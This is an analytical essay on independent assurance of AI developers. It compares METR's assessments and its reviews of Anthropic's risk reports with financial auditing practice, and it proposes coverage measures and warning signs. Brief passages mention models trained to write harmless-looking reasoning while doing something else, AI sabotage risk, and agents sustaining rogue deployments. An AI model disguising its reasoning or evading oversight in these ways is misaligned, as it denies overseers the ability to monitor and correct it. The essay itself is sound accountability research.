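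Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a company that leaves from one that never took part, much like the silent employers in New York. Suppose twenty companies enter assessments and four have a serious problem. Two of those four leave after reading their private reports. The published reports then cover 18 companies, two of which have a serious problem. Although every published finding is correct, readers see a rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%.

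The right to leave also gives a company some bargaining power, since it may withdraw if the assessor contests too many redactions. Nothing suggests that any company in the pilot threatened to do so. The right may also have been necessary, because a company's lawyers might otherwise have refused to enter an untried process, and METR would then have seen none of these internal models.

An assessor could publish the number of companies that started an assessment but not their names. In a large industry this would keep the companies that dropped out anonymous, but there are few frontier developers. If six started and five finished, journalists would ask each likely candidate whether it had dropped out. Companies that wanted to be able to withdraw unnoticed would probably reject even this disclosure.

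### What the redaction statement covers

METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers need this statement because they cannot judge the importance of information they have not seen.

METR decided what was important, which it describes as a subjective judgement. The companies also removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported the main claims. METR did not consider these important enough to qualify the statement or mark each omission in the text.

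Removing supporting details leaves a conclusion unchanged but makes it harder to check. Suppose the lender's assessor concludes that the loan model treats older applicants unfairly, and describes five rejected applications as evidence. The lender has four of them removed. The assessor can truthfully say that the redactions do not affect the conclusion, but a sceptical reader has one case to examine instead of five.

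Companies could also ask for anonymity instead of the removal of findings. Readers may then learn that a developer has a weakness, but not which developer. This is useful for policy but not for choosing a supplier.

### How working relationships affected METR's judgement

METR depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses, and it acknowledges that this affected the pilot. This dependence was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR more selective about which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

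An assessor who leaves out weak and irrelevant claims, as any careful writer would, may apply this test more strictly to criticism than to praise, so that the remaining errors favour the companies. Avoiding comparisons is more clearly harmful, because a company with poor safeguards faces less pressure if readers can't see that its rivals do better.

A commenter on the summary thought that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. This is probably true of any voluntary assessment. Financial auditors also depend on their clients for fees, but a listed company that argues with its auditor still has to have one, while a developer that argues with METR can go without an assessment.

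METR stands by its conclusions, but it says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and it wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports instead of writing one itself. The earliest review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted texts and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

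METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. A few mattered to its assessment, including one that hid an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than an earlier model. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the figure private but could not directly verify it, so readers had to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic.

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic initially answered that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else. METR was able to ask for details, which led Anthropic to investigate, find that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise its report.

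METR cannot publish Anthropic's answers to that list. It tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

For the Opus 4.6 report in early 2026, METR applied the same criteria to five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, though Anthropic could have released part of one with fairly little downside.

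These criteria apply only to text that a company has written and then removed. METR did not assess whether Anthropic's report should have included the information Anthropic disclosed privately. For example, Anthropic told METR in correspondence that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments. It added that staff had done a basic check of whether the unscanned environments looked more worrying than the others. A fact that was never in the report leaves no visible redaction to alert readers, and the public knows about this one because METR included it in its review.

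Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after seeing METR's comments, and the revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends its review of the original, so readers can see how the report looked before an outsider checked it. Investors usually get less, because auditors seldom publish the errors that management corrected before releasing the accounts.

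Anthropic could have vetoed the entire Opus 4.6 review, but METR only reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic had let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. In the later pilot, METR controlled the public text, but a company could drop out of it without outsiders noticing. For readers worried about suppressed findings, a veto over an announced review may be less harmful than an unnoticed withdrawal from an unannounced one.

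### Reviews of a single section

METR reviewed only one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the one on whether AI could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Much of that evidence came from a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wanted Anthropic to expand the survey. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

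"METR reviewed the Risk Report and agreed with it" would therefore be a misleading summary, because it would imply that METR agreed with sections it had not reviewed, including the discussion of biological weapons, which overlooked the human-feedback platforms. It would also omit METR's criticism of the section it did review. Part of the evidence was in an unpublished supplement that METR received, which included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

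A review can also cover a whole section without much investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the August report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact this review too. It made no redactions, but this offers limited reassurance because the reviewers had seen little beyond the report itself.

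Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed it mainly from information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, but a reader who sees only "tested by METR" would probably imagine a more independent examination.

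### The November assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's closest look at Anthropic led to the heaviest redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, without payment, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

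METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

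Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason. If AI is speeding up AI research, publishing the details could help rivals do the same and might increase the danger that METR was investigating. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

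Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had described the general approach three weeks earlier. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

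This arrangement works best when the evidence points clearly in one direction, because another competent evaluator would probably agree with METR. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that another expert might have judged differently.

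Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued against this kind of reliance in September. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators are too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable but wants developers to learn from each other's safety work, and sees publication as the main way they do. Anthropic's redactions were meant to stop rivals from learning. The two aims are compatible when safety methods can be separated from training methods, but evidence about faster research is mostly about training.

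The wording of a public report can also give a different impression from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. They learned this because an outsider had read the private version.

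### How auditors treat missing evidence

Under ISAE 3000, an assessor who cannot get enough evidence about something inside the scope has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one (a disclaimer) or withdraw. A qualified conclusion is for a serious but contained gap. The lender's assessor might write that the loan model met the criteria "except for decisions made in March, for which the lender provided no records". A disclaimer is for a gap that could affect the whole conclusion. For a US audit of internal control, the PCAOB standard allows only a disclaimer or withdrawal.

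Most of the redactions in METR's reports would not count as scope limitations, because METR saw the evidence that was withheld from readers. Financial auditors keep their working papers confidential too. Investors accept this because auditors follow detailed rules, investors can sue them, and PCAOB inspectors read the working papers of some audits. No regulator checks METR's files in this way, and researchers have no settled method for measuring how much AI speeds up research. Published evidence therefore matters more for METR's conclusions than for an auditor's.

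In 2025, METR could not verify the computing estimate or interview more than one employee. These problems were closer to a scope limitation, for which an accountant might have qualified the conclusion. METR disclosed both in an appendix and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Many readers never open an appendix. A qualification is harder to miss because it is part of the conclusion, so anyone who quotes the conclusion has to include it or visibly cut it.

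The table compares the main features of audit practice with METR's arrangements.

| Audit practice | Has METR's work copied it? |
|---|---|
| The auditor states the date or period that the conclusion covers | Yes |
| The auditor controls the wording of the conclusion | Yes in the pilot, but Anthropic could veto the October 2026 review and edit the Mythos 5.1 summary |
| The auditor discloses serious restrictions | Mostly, through redaction statements that depend on METR's view of what is important |
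| A serious restriction changes the conclusion itself | Not as a fixed rule |
| Outsiders learn that an engagement ended early | Not in the pilot |

METR has copied financial auditing's disclosure of restrictions more fully than the consequences that follow from them. A US listed company must report its auditor's resignation to the SEC within four business days, and investors may sell its shares. A developer that leaves a voluntary assessment faces no comparable consequences, and an assessor who penalised every restriction might soon have no developers to assess. But without forcing a company to reveal trade secrets, an assessor could announce each engagement when it starts, as Anthropic allowed for the Opus 4.6 review, and state serious restrictions in the same sentence as the conclusion.

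### Cut-off dates and bridge letters

The date on the cover of an assurance report is usually later than the date its conclusion applies to. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor gives an opinion on internal control as of the date of management's assessment, normally the last day of the financial year. The auditor usually has to test the controls over the annual accounts after that date, because staff prepare the accounts then. The largest listed companies have 60 days from the end of the financial year to file their annual reports.

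METR's pilot had a similar delay. The assessment period ended on 16 March and the report came out on 19 May, 64 days later. A company's controls over invoices seldom change much in two months, but METR expected that within months agents would be able to sustain substantially more robust rogue deployments. Part of that change could have happened before publication.

The gap was longer for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on 5 November and assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July. That gap of 113 days is slightly longer than the usual interval between a frontier developer's major releases, and METR had published its summary on the newer Mythos 5.1 two months before the review. METR agreed that the July models' catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning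 threshold. The review helps readers judge whether Anthropic assessed itself well in July, but not how dangerous its models were in November.

Waiting until after release can improve the evidence. METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents. An assessor who reports before release cannot draw on that experience.

Companies that issue SOC reports often cover the time between two reports with a bridge letter, also called a gap letter. Suppose the chatbot's software company has a report for the twelve months to 30 September, and the lender's financial year ends on 31 December. In the letter, the software company's managers state that they know of no material changes to its controls since September, or list any they know of. The lender then has audited evidence for the first nine months of its year and the managers' unaudited statement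 for the last three.

The software company's auditor does not sign the bridge letter or test anything for it. Bridge letters usually cover no more than about three months, and a much longer one may mean that the next report is late. A lender that files the letter with the report may forget that only the report provides assurance. The lender's own auditor should be more careful, because the PCAOB standard requires additional work when a significant period has passed since the tests in a SOC report.

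A frontier developer could rarely claim that nothing material had changed in three months. It would be more useful for the developer to list changes such as new internal models, wider agent permissions and safeguards that staff had switched off. The list would still be the developer's own statement, but readers could use it to see when an old conclusion no longer applied.

In its sabotage reports, Anthropic tries to deal with this in advance by stating the conditions under which its conclusions extend to later models. One condition in the 2025 report was that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with possibly weaker safeguards. METR noticed that the Opus 4.6 report omitted this condition and asked Anthropic to include it, because the report's argument about sabotage at other developers depended on it. Outsiders might notice if a rival started using Claude that widely,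 but they could not see a new internal model or a change in how Anthropic monitors it.

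## Calculating how much an assurance report leaves out

FTD told investors that its conclusion on controls excluded 52% of its assets. An AI assurance report needs a measure other than assets, because a system that could do a lot of harm may be worth almost nothing on the balance sheet. Two calculations could help. One estimates how much of an organisation's AI risk falls within the scope. The other counts how many of the controls that a single service depends on have been tested. Both are proposals, and no known AI assurance standard requires either.

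### The coverage formula

The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the number of systems in scope by the number the organisation has. This gives a tool that drafts adverts the same importance as one that rejects loan applications. Counting the people each system affects is an improvement, but it still treats a clumsy advert and a rejected loan as equally bad. A third version also allows for how badly a system can harm each person:

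Coverage = (exposure × severity, added up over the systems in scope) ÷ (exposure × severity, added up over all systems)

Exposure is the number of people a system affects in a year. Someone affected by two systems counts once for each. Severity is how much harm a serious failure would typically do to one of those people, on a scale where a minor failure scores 1. If a wrong answer about opening hours scores 1, a wrongful loan rejection that is ten times as bad scores 10. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every score leaves coverage unchanged.

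*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives a similar reason for concentrating scrutiny on some government systems. A chatbot that answers common questions on an agency's website poses different risks from a system that denies welfare benefits.

The formula leaves out how likely each system is to fail. A full estimate of expected harm would include that likelihood, but the organisation often doesn't know it until somebody has examined the system, and an optimistic guess would make the examination look unnecessary. For much the same reason, financial auditors disregard a company's controls when they decide which accounts are significant.

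### A bank with five AI systems

Suppose a bank pays for assurance on three of its five AI systems. It leaves out the loan-screening model of a lender it has just bought, and an outside vendor's agent that freezes accounts it flags for possible fraud. The agent has the highest severity because a wrongly frozen account can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

| System | In scope? | People affected a year | Severity | Exposure × severity |
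|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Yes | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Document search | Yes | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Marketing copy | Yes | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Acquired lender's loan screening | No | 300,000 | 10 | 3,000,000 |
| Vendor's account-freezing agent | No | 200,000 | 20 | 4,000,000 |
| Total | | 3,500,000 | | 10,000,000 |

Coverage is 60% by number of systems, 86% by number of people and 30% by weighted exposure. All three figures are accurate, and a bank that wanted to impress its customers would quote the 86%.

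The weighted figure also shows that the bank could have covered more with three examinations. Examining the chat assistant, the loan screening and the agent would have covered 90% of the weighted exposure. The agent and the loan screening would probably cost more to examine than the marketing tool, so the comparison favors this alternative a little. Still, a bank that says it could afford only three examinations should be able to explain why it chose the three it did.

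The severity scores are judgements, so the bank should test how much the coverage figure depends on them. Halving the two high scores, to 5 and 10, raises coverage to 46%. Doubling them lowers it to 18%. To push coverage above half, the bank would have to cut both scores by more than 57%, which would mean treating a wrongful loan rejection as only about four times as bad as a poor answer from the chat assistant. Reasonable people could disagree about whether coverage is 20% or 45%, but most would agree that the assessor missed more than half of the risk.

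Another weakness of counting systems is that somebody has to decide what counts as one system. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) of how the tax authority (the IRS) manages its AI, describes a disagreement about this. The IRS had a tool that helped select tax returns for audit, first for research and later for enforcement in two other business units. It listed all three uses as one entry. GAO thought each use needed its own entry because each could carry different risks, but the IRS disagreed.

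The bank could exploit this by listing its chat assistant as ten separate systems, one for each language. It would then have 12 of 14 systems in scope, and coverage by number would rise from 60% to 86%. Weighted coverage would stay at 30%, because the ten entries would still account for the same 2,000,000 people in total. A company also cannot hide a large exclusion by dividing it into many small ones, because the formula adds them up.

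The measures can also differ widely at the IRS. Its list of 126 AI uses included 13 voice bots and chatbots, about a tenth of the total, and these handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. Another tool holds tax refunds it flags for possible identity theft until an employee has reviewed the case. It presumably affects far fewer people than the bots, but its mistakes delay money that taxpayers are owed.

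### How complete AI inventories are

The formula requires a list of every system, including those outside the scope. Internal auditors already make a similar list. Gomez and colleagues describe a planning method in which auditors study the organisation and its risks, build an "audit universe" of everything they could examine, and only then choose what to examine.

If the list is incomplete, the total is too small and coverage looks too high. Suppose the bank doesn't know about the account-freezing agent because it came as part of a larger product. The total falls to 6,000,000 and calculated coverage rises to 50%. If the bank also leaves out the acquired lender, calculated coverage rises to 100%. True coverage equals calculated coverage multiplied by the share of weighted exposure that the list contains. With only the agent missing, that is 50% × 60%, or 30%.

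The best evidence on how often lists are incomplete comes from the US government, whose agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 GAO reported that 15 of the 20 inventories it analysed contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Auditors later found that the IRS had left some uses out of its inventory altogether, including the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometrics. Officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The criminal investigation unit had also left out tools that gather online information to build cases, and it planned to add seven uses. Seven is a small number beside 126, but these tools could contribute to somebody's prosecution, so leaving them out would distort a weighted figure much more than a simple count.

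A procurement official told GAO that the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents, so more uses may be missing. The IRS also listed some uses very late. For example, it began work in November 2022 on a system to identify possible insider threats but did not list it until June 2025.

According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the Small Business Administration believed it had no AI to report for 2021 to 2023, although it had used machine learning to look for fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials said the agency missed this system because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

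These look like oversights, and some gaps in public lists are lawful. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department calls its own inventory incomplete because of legal restrictions on sharing information. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses and had 107 on its internal list. If an assessor had examined 30 of the published uses, an outsider would have calculated that the assessment covered 61% of uses, but it would have covered only 28% of those on the internal list.

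Even the number of published records is sometimes unclear. The UK requires government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. In July, Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that public bodies had published over 70 records. In November, Murray (2025), in another answer titled *Public Sector*, gave the number as over 36. Murray's figure may have been out of date.

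The evidence for private companies comes mainly from surveys. Larridin's *New study shows C-suite leaders highly confident in AI ROI* (2026) reports that 38% of more than 350 senior leaders at large companies said they had a complete inventory of their AI applications. Optro found that 25% of the companies it surveyed had full visibility of their AI. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether employees were using unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. The figure for AI agents was 21.1%.

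The surveys used different questions, so their percentages are not comparable. Larridin, Optro and AvePoint also sell software for managing AI or its risks, so they benefit if customers think they have lost track of their AI. The surveys could also understate the problem, since an executive who says the inventory is complete may not know what it lacks. They support the conclusion that many large companies could not calculate the formula's denominator today, but they can't show how much weighted exposure is missing.

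Inventories can improve, but one that contains all the required information can still be wrong. The Department of Homeland Security expanded its checks on entries in October 2024 after criticism from GAO. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 inventory contained the required information. That inventory listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but a later version gave its start date as June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

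An assessor could estimate what is missing by comparing the inventory with records that people keep for other reasons. The assessor might take a random sample of the bank's software contracts, ask each supplier whether its product uses AI, and check whether the inventory lists the products that do. If 20 products use AI and the inventory lists only 14 of them, it is probably missing a substantial share of the AI the bank buys. This method would not find free tools that employees use without permission.

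### Who sets the severity scores

The bank could also raise its weighted coverage from 30% to 86% without examining anything more, by rating the severity of loan screening and account freezing as 1.

US agencies already make a cruder version of this judgement. They classify an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. High-impact uses need testing, monitoring and other safeguards. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched entries across three years of inventories to see how such classifications changed. Of 272 uses that agencies had rated as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the top category in 2025. For most of the 44, agencies gave no reason or only a template sentence. The government had merged two older categories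 into one, but this does not obviously explain the downgrades, because the new definition covers the same kinds of effects.

The Department of Homeland Security made further changes in July 2026. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the risk information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that when the department decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". The department did explain another downgrade, saying that the tool only helped staff search visa data, and it raised the rating of an airport screening tool. Agencies had until 3 April to provide the safeguards for high-impact systems or stop using them, which gave them a reason to prefer lower ratings, though nothing shows that this was the motive.

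Das and colleagues recommend that agencies give a reason for every reclassification. An organisation that publishes a coverage figure could do the same and also show what coverage would have been under the old scores. It would help if someone other than management set the scores before anyone chose the scope. People affected by the systems should have a say, because a bank's staff may underestimate what it is like to lose access to an account for a week.

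Outsiders can rarely supply the scores themselves. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They found that registers rarely had fields for risks, appeals or outside evaluation.

### Catastrophic risks and a plain list

Weighted coverage works poorly for disasters that are unlikely but enormous. Suppose the organisation in the table also develops frontier models, and 3,000 employees use an unexamined internal model that could help someone build a biological weapon. With a severity of 20, the model adds 60,000 to the total and coverage stays at about 30%. With a severity of 1,000,000, it adds 3 billion and coverage falls to 0.1%. The result depends almost entirely on the severity score, which nobody knows how to estimate. The exposure figure is also doubtful, because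 most victims of such a weapon would not be among the 3,000 people who use the model.

For these risks, the organisation should publish a plain list of the high-severity systems it excluded, explaining what each system does, whom it could harm, why nobody examined it and when somebody will. The bank's list might include this entry: "This agent freezes accounts when it detects possible fraud, which affects about 200,000 customers a year. The vendor did not agree to an examination. We will include the agent in our 2027 report or replace it."

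The US definition of high-impact would be a reasonable test of which ordinary systems belong on the list. A frontier developer would also need to list any model that reaches the developer's own danger thresholds, and any group of people who can use such a model without the normal safeguards. If the developer cannot safely publish the details, it could describe the system in general terms. GAO suggested something similar for the IRS's sensitive law-enforcement tools, with brief entries in the main inventory and the details in a separate one.

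A list of the dangerous systems that were not examined is harder to manipulate than the percentage of systems that were, because examining ten more harmless systems raises the percentage but removes nothing from the list. The list still depends on the organisation to recognise which systems are dangerous.

### The share of necessary controls tested

The coverage formula treats a system in scope as fully covered, even if it relies on suppliers whose controls nobody has tested. A second measure deals with this:

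Share tested = necessary controls that someone independent has tested ÷ all necessary controls

A control is necessary if the service would not be safe or secure without it. Suppose the lender's chatbot depends on 20 necessary controls across its chain of four companies. The software company's report includes tests of eight, so a lender that reads only this report sees test results for 40% of the controls. The cloud host's report adds six, the model provider's four and the labelling firm's one, which brings the share to 95%. None of the four reports covers the remaining control, the screening of the labellers.

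Even when the figure is 95%, one untested control can be enough to expose customers' conversations, so the lender should ask for the names of the untested controls along with the percentage. The measure is most useful for showing how little one report covers and how much the lender gains by obtaining the other reports.

A control counts once, even if two auditors tested it. Tests from before the period and bridge letters don't count. A control that failed its test counts as tested, but the failure has to appear next to the percentage.

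The organisation's statement that it has done the tests should not count either. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes an inspection by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. IRS managers said they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI uses, but the inspectors found testing documents for only one of the five cases they reviewed. The managers may have been right, but an outsider would have evidence for only 20% of those cases.

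It is also hard to say which controls are necessary. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing how the parts of AI systems fit together, found growing interest but inconsistent terms and methods. The lists of assumed controls in SOC reports are a good starting point, though they may be incomplete. Each control needs a note of which users and systems the test covered, since a test of Anthropic's classifiers on its public products would not have covered the labellers.

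## Warning signs in assurance documents and their error rates

An outsider can rarely calculate coverage, because only the organisation has the full list of its AI systems. A loan applicant or a journalist usually has a certificate, a press release and perhaps two years of reports. These documents can still contain warning signs, which are evidence that the scope is misleading but not proof.

### Twelve signs

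The table gives the usual innocent explanation for each sign, which a reader should consider before suspecting anyone. The last column grades the evidence. "Tested" means researchers compared large numbers of companies with and without the sign and found that their later outcomes differed. "Case" means the sign appeared in a documented AI case. "Analogy" means the concern is inferred from other fields. All the tests used US companies' financial reporting, and no published test appears to cover AI assurance.

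| Warning sign | Where to look | Usual innocent explanation | Question to ask next | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report leaves out a newly bought business | Scope note in the annual or risk report | Too little time since the purchase | How big is it, and which report will include it? | Tested |
| Only the organisation itself reached the conclusion | Signatures on the report | It is small, or the law requires no outside assessor | When will an outsider examine it? | Tested |
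| Redactions carry no comment from an assessor | Public version of the report | Trade secrets or security | Has an outsider read the full text? | Tested for redactions in general |
| A definition changes without explanation | Two versions of a framework, side by side | Somebody tidied the wording | What would the old definition have covered? | Tested for changed wording in general |
| Public claims go beyond the scope statement | Website or press release, next to the certificate | Marketing staff shortened a long description | Can I see the scope statement? | Case |
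| A high-severity use leaves the scope or drops to a lower risk category | Two successive reports or inventories | The use ended, or the old rating was wrong | Who made the change, and why? | Case |
| No report tests a supplier's control | Lists of assumed controls in SOC reports | The supplier cannot afford a report | Who last tested it, and when? | Case |
| The organisation keeps no record of deciding that a rule does not apply | Its website or a public register | It has no such system | Which tools do you use, and which part of the definition do they not meet? | Case |
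| The developer tests models only at release | Dates in system cards | Staff use nothing stronger than the public model | What is the most capable model your staff use today? | Case |
| The cut-off date comes before a major change | Period covered, next to later announcements | Reports take months to write | What has changed since then? | Case |
| An exclusion has no stated size | Scope section | Nobody has measured it | How many people does it affect, and how badly? | Analogy |
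| The same exclusion returns every year | Successive reports | There is still no money or method | What have you done about it since last year? | Analogy |

### What researchers have tested

The exemption for newly bought businesses is the warning sign with the best support. Kravet et al. and Carnes et al. used different samples, and both found more restatements among the companies that used the exemption.

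There is also some evidence that conclusions are less reliable when no outsider has checked them. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that, among companies that had declared their controls effective, restatement rates were 46% higher where only management had assessed the controls than where an auditor had also examined them. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) mentions a similar finding from the agency's work in 2013. Companies without an auditor's report on controls are mostly small and may make more errors anyway, so the missing auditor may explain only part of the difference, but a reader can still treat the missing report as a sign that errors are more likely.

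Redactions are harder to interpret. US companies may black out parts of important contracts they file with the SEC if publication would help competitors and the information does not matter to investors. The accounting researchers Bao, Kim and Su tested whether companies also use this right to hide bad news (*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022).

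The study used short selling as an indicator of bad news that managers knew about and the public did not. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. The study subtracted the short selling that other factors could explain. When a company had a lot of unexplained short selling, it tended to make more requests to redact in the following quarter, and its profits and share price then tended to do worse. When a company made requests while unexplained short selling was low, it tended to do better afterwards, which suggests that it was protecting a valuable secret.

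A redaction can therefore hide either a failing product or a promising one. The link between redactions and bad news was stronger at companies that faced less risk of lawsuits and less monitoring by institutional investors. Voluntary AI reports probably carry less legal risk than securities filings, so unexplained redactions in them deserve at least as much attention as those in filings. The study did not examine whether a comment from an independent reader makes a redaction less worrying, so that part of the warning sign is an inference from METR's practice.

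*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) tested changed wording as a warning sign by comparing US companies' successive quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014. An investor who bet against the companies that changed their text and bought the ones that did not would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the study's benchmarks predicted. Changes to the passages on top executives, lawsuits and risks were especially informative. Share prices did not react until the bad news emerged later, which suggests that investors had not compared the reports when they came out.

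This supports comparing two versions of a safety framework side by side, which takes a few minutes with ordinary software. But Cohen and colleagues studied every kind of rewording rather than changes to definitions or scope in particular, so the size of the effect they found cannot be applied to AI.

The signs graded "case" have weaker support. HireVue's announcement made broader claims than the audit it described, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before its system card came out. Such cases show that a sign can accompany a gap, but not how often it appears without one. Some cases do not even establish a gap. US agencies removed 44 AI uses from the top risk category, giving no specific reason for most of them, but nobody has established that the new ratings were wrong.

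### False alarms and missed problems

Even a tested warning sign is wrong most of the time. Audit Analytics counted about 3,700 audited SOX 404 reports for fiscal 2017, of which about 390 used the acquisition exemption. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that 16% of the companies behind those 390 reports later restated their accounts, against 8% of the rest. Treating the exemption as a warning sign would then be wrong for 84% of the companies that used it.

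| | Reports | Later restated (assumed) | Did not restate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the exemption | 390 | 62 | 328 |
| Did not use it | 3,310 | 265 | 3,045 |
| Total | 3,700 | 327 | 3,373 |

On these assumptions, the exemption doubles the risk of a restatement, but 84% of the companies that used it never restate. About 81% of restatements come from companies that did not use it, so an investor who sold every company that used the exemption would still own most of the companies that later restated.

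A much stronger warning sign would have the same problem. If 32% of the companies using the exemption restated, four times the rate among the others, 68% of them would still not have restated. Companies that did not use the exemption would still account for most restatements, also 68% by coincidence.

The share of missed problems also depends on which companies are compared. Many of the 3,700 companies had presumably bought nothing that year, so they had no exemption to use. CPA Practice Advisor's *Investors Still Want Sarbanes-Oxley* (2019) reports that buyers used the exemption in 35% of the 1,803 acquisitions studied by Carnes and colleagues. With the same assumed rates, deals without the exemption would account for about 48% of the restatements instead of 81%, while the share of false alarms would stay at 84%. It is therefore better to compare a company that excluded its acquisition with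 others that made one than with the whole market.

A reader could also look only at large exclusions. In just over 100 of the fiscal 2017 reports (about 3%), the acquired business had assets or revenue of around 20% of the buyer's. Kravet and colleagues studied roughly this kind of deal, so their results apply better to these companies than to all 390. The reader would have about a quarter as many companies to check, but would miss problems in the smaller deals.

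A company's first examination by an outside auditor is a related sign for which published rates exist. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022), auditors found ineffective controls in 5.8% of all their reports for fiscal 2021, but in 28.4% of their first reports on a company. About 72% of the newly examined companies therefore passed. The rate for first reports was a record, though it had been at least 10% in almost every year since 2004.

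These rates are also the closest thing to evidence about an exclusion that is repeated every year. The first outside examination of something finds serious faults fairly often. The comparison is inexact because companies in their first year of these audits have often just grown past a size threshold, and their controls may not have kept up.

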